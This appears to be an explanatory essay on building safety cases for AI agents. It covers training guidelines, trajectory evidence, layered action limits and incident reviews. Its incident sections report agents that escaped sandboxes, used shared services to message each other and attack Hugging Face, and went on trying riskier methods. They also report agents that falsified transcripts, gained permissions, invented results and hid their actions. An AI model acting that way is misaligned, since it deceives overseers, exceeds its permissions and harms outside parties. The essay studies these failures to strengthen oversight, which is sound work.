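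On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars. For alignment, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalize models that exploit the test environment, and set thresholds that block a run if a model recognizes tests too often. The programs that grade a model should not have access to its written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions. For containment, developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandboxes, or isolated environments, that hold it. For monitoring, a live system should alert a person on call and be able to pause the run. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

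The first pillar supports an argument from dispositions, and the other two support an argument from safeguards. There is no inability argument, which makes sense because the training is meant to give the model new abilities.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes proposed rules for the people overseeing a training run. Several senior managers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run should hold them accountable for the safety case. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. These rules are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model.

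OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by employees or customers. thezvi considered them a great improvement but not enough for a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and wanted attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even when a safeguard prevents them. This matters for the safety argument because a blocked attempt is evidence that the safeguard works but also that the model is disposed to misbehave.

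A list of good practices is closer to a prescriptive standard than to a safety case, so developers still have to make the safety argument for each run.

### Where the proposal stands

OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified this.

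According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company does not appear to have published a completed case, so outsiders can't judge the arguments.

They will have to rely partly on four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which signed agreements with OpenAI in November to examine its models and safeguards. Apollo may publish its findings, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher's complaint that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's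 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) These limits matter most for claims about what models have done in internal use, because employees are most likely to know of an incident that the monitors missed.

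OpenAI has since suggested that other companies should have a similar duty. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a proposal that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

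OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much better at long tasks without coming closer to the limit, unless the other evaluations showed the improvement.

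## Evidence from trials, action limits and incidents of software agents

The safety case for a software agent needs evidence of what the agent does when it can use tools. Developers get most of this evidence from recorded runs, or trajectories, which list every message, tool call and result from the start of a task to its end. These recordings cost far less to make than films of hazards such as a person stepping in front of a train. An agent can therefore have a much larger test set than a vehicle, although deciding what the recordings prove is harder than collecting them.

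### What a recorded run shows

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 recorded runs, four for each of 114 tasks, from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent provides technical support for a phone company. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and a second language model played the customer.

τ²-bench scores a run by its outcome. In one run, the agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended, restored the line anyway and then handed the customer over to a human. The company's policy forbids restoring such a line, but the scoring program required only the handover, so the run counted as a success.

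Huang added further checks one at a time:

| Check | What it looks for | Runs flagged | Runs flagged by at least one check so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A wrong outcome | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of one of 19 policy rules | 338 | 391 |
| Support checker | An action or claim that the agent's own information does not justify | 117 | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Signs that the run is going to fail | 183 | 407 |

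The rule checker made the biggest difference. Of the 225 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 160 broke at least one rule. Many of the rules concern minor steps, such as confirming that the phone recognizes its SIM card after the customer reinserts it. Even so, the success rate would be badly misleading as evidence that the agent follows company policy.

Some bad decisions break no rule. In another run, the agent looked up a customer's data use twice, found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and said there was plenty left. It then sold the customer an extra gigabyte for $2. The agent had followed the rule requiring it to check data use before such a sale. Only the support checker caught the problem, because it compares each sale with what the agent has just read.

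The warning monitor added little because Huang had trained it on the benchmark's scores. Its agreement with the benchmark is therefore not independent confirmation. It caught 161 of the 231 runs with a wrong outcome but none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after its contract had ended.

Huang used simplified versions of published checking methods, so these counts don't show how accurate the original methods are.

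### What the record leaves open

No check flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not count them as safe. Each check tests for one kind of failure, and these runs may contain other kinds.

Huang ties every result to a deployment, which consists of the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including the users. Changing any of these creates a new deployment, and the old results do not automatically apply to it. Each requirement also has one of three standards of proof:

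| Standard | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Suite | In a named set of runs, the requirement applied at least a set number of times and the agent never broke it. |
| Risk | For a stated mix of tasks, the chance of a breach is below a limit, at a stated confidence. |
| Exact | Under stated assumptions, no run of the deployment can break the requirement. |

Seven of the 20 rules that Huang took from the company's policy met the suite standard. For example, the agent never made more than one tool call per message in the 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the zero-failure rule would put the breach rate at no more than 0.66%. However, four runs of the same task are likely to go wrong in the same way, so Huang counts only the 114 tasks, which gives a limit of 2.6%. Even this limit applies to a real phone company only if the benchmark's tasks resemble a random sample of its customers'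 requests.

Huang records each requirement in a ledger as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The residual is what remains after all the checks, which includes the unflagged runs, the requirements without good enough evidence, and the requirements that nobody has written down. For instance, somebody could mislead an agent by showing it only carefully chosen true facts. The agent might then break no listed rule and act consistently with everything it had read. Huang's checks would miss this because none of them tests where the facts came from or whether any are missing.

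A low rate of wrong outcomes doesn't show that an agent follows its rules, because it can break a rule and still reach the right outcome. If tests show that the agent reaches a wrong outcome in at most 2% of tasks, it could still break a rule in up to 100% of them. To establish a lower figure, the team also needs an upper limit on the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the right outcome by breaking a rule.

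### Refusing an action before it happens

The agent was not allowed to restore a line after its contract had ended. This rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes. Huang replayed the recordings through a gate, a program that checks each tool call before it takes effect and can block it. The gate for this rule blocked all 30 calls.

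The evidence shows 30 breaches by the original agent. Adding the gate lets the team claim that no run will break the rule, provided that every call passes through the gate, the gate records what the agent has read about the contract, and the company's own records are correct. The gate can't detect that a contract has ended if the database lists it as active.

Huang did not let the agent continue after a refusal, so the replay provides no evidence about what it might have done next, such as apologizing to the customer or looking for another way to restore the line. Although a gate can stop a forbidden repair, it also can't enforce duties to act, such as testing the phone after a repair.

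### Three layers of limits

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general system of limits. Each layer checks an agent's plan or actions as soon as the necessary information is available. If a layer's assumption is true, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The paper's example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring them water if they need it.

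| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorized person made the request. | The plan matches the request and breaks no policy or ethical rule. | The layer rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. |
| Operational | The user layer's guarantee holds. | The robot acts only in approved conditions and has less freedom when they get worse. | The layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. |
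| Functional | The operational layer's guarantee holds. | The robot hits nobody, limits its force, and corrects itself or stops after any violation. | The robot waits when a resident enters the corridor. |

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the chances that the three guarantees hold. The robot is unsafe only if at least one of them fails, and the chance of this is never greater than the three chances of failure added together. Therefore:

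P(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the robot is safe in at least 77% of tasks. This bound holds even if the layers do not fail independently, which is useful because more than one layer may use the same language model.

Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies the chance that the first guarantee holds by the chance that each later one holds if all the earlier ones do. Their example gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these conditional chances from an agent's runs, because each step depends on the steps before it.

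The other results are less reliable. A second "lower bound" adds the chances that pairs of layers fail together, which gives 0.830. But one of the example's two exact formulas gives a true value of 0.826, so 0.830 can't be a lower bound. The other exact formula gives 0.857, so the illustrative inputs can't all be true at once. A safety case could use only the simple bound of 0.77.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no design with fewer than three stages can certify all three kinds of safety. Their proof counts a single component that makes three checks in turn as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it shows that the checks must happen at different times. It does not show that engineers must build three separate parts, although separate parts would be easier to audit.

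The proposal also suits robots better than office software, because the user layer has to approve a plan before the agent observes anything. A refund agent, for example, must look up an order before anyone can tell whether the policy allows a refund.

The guarantees do not cover whether the robot does its job, and they apply only to a single agent. Bensalem and colleagues expect that groups of agents will need another layer to trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

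### Tests of agents and of their limits

Bensalem and colleagues cite several tests of earlier agents, and of tools that enforce limits on them:

| Test or tool | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSafetyBench | Scores 16 popular agents on the safety of their content and their behaviour | No agent scored above 60%. The scores were 68.4% for content and 30.4% for behaviour. |
| Agent Security Bench | Attacks agents | More than 84% of attacks succeeded in some tests. |
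| Test of out-of-domain requests | Checks whether language models recognize requests outside their domain | The models missed 12% of direct requests and 71% of those altered to deceive them. |
| AgentSpec | Checks an agent's actions against rules that engineers write | It prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. |
| ShieldAgent | Extracts rules from policy documents and checks agents against them in six web environments | It found 90.1% of the relevant rules. |
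| Agent-C | Prevents an agent from producing actions that break rules about order and timing | The agents followed every such rule in retail and airline tests. |

The gap between content and behaviour in the first test suggests that companies that only filter what an agent writes could miss harmful actions. An agent may refuse to describe a harmful act and still carry out a similar one with its tools.

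Preventing 90% of unsafe actions helps considerably against accidents, but it protects poorly against an attacker who can keep trying. If one attack in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Agent-C's perfect score is more impressive, but in Huang's terms it meets only the suite standard, and only for the rules that someone had written down.

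### Keeping the refund agent within its scope

Suppose the invented online shop has to deal with one concern, that its refund agent acts outside its authorized scope. Its engineers could borrow the method of Schnitzer and colleagues and break the concern into sub-goals, each with a verifiable requirement:

| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden payments | The payment server rejects every refund that is above €100, to a card other than the one that paid, or for an order more than 60 days old. | Verification of the server's rules, and a review showing that the agent has no other way to make a payment |
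| No refunds without a return | The server pays only if the warehouse has recorded the return. | Tests with and without a recorded return, and spot checks of the warehouse's records |
| No access to other customers' data | During a task, the agent can open only the records of the customer who wrote. | Attempts to open other records with the agent's login |
| Few attempts to exceed the scope | The agent attempts a forbidden action in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. | 29,956 independent tasks without an attempt |
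| A quick halt | The agent stops within ten seconds of a forbidden attempt. | Staged attempts at random times |
| New evidence after a change | No new model, prompt or tool enters service before the team has repeated the tests. | Release records |

The second row stops refunds to people who have returned nothing, which the original scope allowed.

The server blocks forbidden payments, but only the kinds somebody has thought to forbid, so the shop still needs the fourth row. An agent that often tries to exceed its limits is more likely to find a gap in them.

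The number of tasks comes from the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,955.8, which rounds up to 29,956

The tasks have to be independent, so if 7,489 different requests are run four times each, the safe count is 7,489 tasks, which supports a limit of 4 in 10,000.

Dividing the claim among three layers would not save any testing. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each layer could fail in at most 1 in 30,000 tasks. To be 95% confident in all three layers together, the team would then need almost 123,000 clean tasks for each one. Layers reduce testing only if engineers can prove some of the guarantees, as they can for the payment server. A proven guarantee adds no risk as long as its assumptions are true.

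### Hostile customers and model updates

The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies only if future requests come from the same mix as the tests. A hostile customer breaks this assumption by choosing the request. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains wording that makes the agent attempt a forbidden refund. A test of 29,956 random emails has a 74% chance of containing no such email, but a fraudster who knows the wording can cause that attempt every time.

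To solve this, the shop needs evidence from people who try hard to mislead the agent, and limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as those on the payment server. More random tests would not solve the problem.

A model update invalidates the inference even if the customers stay the same, because the 29,956 clean runs came from a model that no longer answers the emails. Bensalem and colleagues note that their layers can stay in place after an update, but the team must re-estimate all the probabilities. The verification of the payment server remains valid because it did not depend on the model.

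If each task takes two minutes and 100 copies of the agent run at once, repeating the whole set of tests takes about ten hours, far less than a carmaker would need to repeat its tests. But the supplier still has to tell the shop about the update.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recommends tracking each assumption, so that evidence relying on it stops counting when the assumption no longer holds, and keeping a register of what remains unknown. For the shop, the fourth row would automatically be marked as unsupported when the model version changes. Dykstra also warns that people may accept a fluent explanation in place of evidence. If the agent writes that a refund was within policy, the shop still has to check the order.

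### What the Hugging Face incident showed about containment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied heavily on isolation to prevent harm.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains which protections failed or were missing. Together, the two accounts make it possible to identify the claims on which the tests depended:

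| Claim or assumption | What happened | Evidence that would have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet. | Agents reached it by 26 May. | Attempts by equally capable models to leave a copy of the test environment |
| Agents in separate tests cannot communicate. | The first known message dates from 12 May. | A search of every shared service for traces that one agent could leave for another |
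| Monitoring covers dangerous tests. | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests. | A list of running tests compared with a list of monitored ones |
| Staff stop a test after a serious warning. | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the test continue. | A drill with a staged alert |
| An agent stops when it cannot complete a task. | Many agents kept trying increasingly risky methods. | Trials with tasks known to be impossible |

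OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to it, so the test had covered too little of the system. A claim about isolation has to cover everything an agent can reach, and the people who test the isolation need to be at least as skilled as the agent.

OpenAI also had evidence against its claims weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who investigated the June alert traced it to agents using a shared service to communicate. Either observation was a defeater for the claim of isolation, but OpenAI repaired the affected service in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the repair did not know how significant the messages were.

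The assumption about impossible tasks would have been the easiest to test. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The developers could have given agents some of these tasks in a sealed environment to see whether the agents gave up.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent such escapes. If so, a safety case needs evidence, in addition to isolation, that agents stop when they should and that someone will notice if they don't.

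### The same model under different conditions

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding computer systems. The instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring for customers, but it also shows that evidence about the public product did not apply to the internal tests, which would count as a separate deployment in Huang's ledger.

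A hundredfold reduction may still be too small when a company runs many agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests and that a single agent set up the main message board.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. METR did not check this claim. OpenAI had improved a monitor for its review using what it learned from the incident, so a fairer test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

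Messages between agents also undermine the statistical evidence, because agents that share discoveries can all fail for the same reason. If the shop's refund agents can leave notes in a shared customer record, one agent's mistake could spread to the rest. Tests of 29,956 separate copies would not reveal this, so the team also has to test many agents working at once with the records they will share in service.

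### Can investigators trust the record?

Huang's checks depend on the log showing what the agent did. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A safety case that relies on recorded runs therefore needs a claim that the agent can't alter its own record. The evidence could be a comparison of that record with a second log, kept by a system the agent can't access.

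Three researchers investigating the incident spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, who called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. Anyone who uses a language model to check an agent's runs should therefore test whether it detects planted violations.

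OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

### Incidents at other companies

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have escaped from isolated environments to cheat on tasks. Again, the failed assumption was that the environment could contain an agent with a reason to leave. To test this assumption, Anthropic would have needed trials in which cheating was the easiest way to succeed, because an agent that can finish an ordinary task inside the environment has no reason to look for a way out.

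In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from isolated environments, gave themselves more permissions or invented results, and some tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

The 44 incidents are more useful as a source of defeaters than for estimating a failure rate. A company that claims its agent stays within its permissions can check what would prevent each incident in its own system. Estimating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks the agents performed and the share of incidents that anyone noticed.

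Incident reports have to contain enough detail for this to work. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would determine which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether their training caused the incident. They would need permission to run the models and examine the training data.
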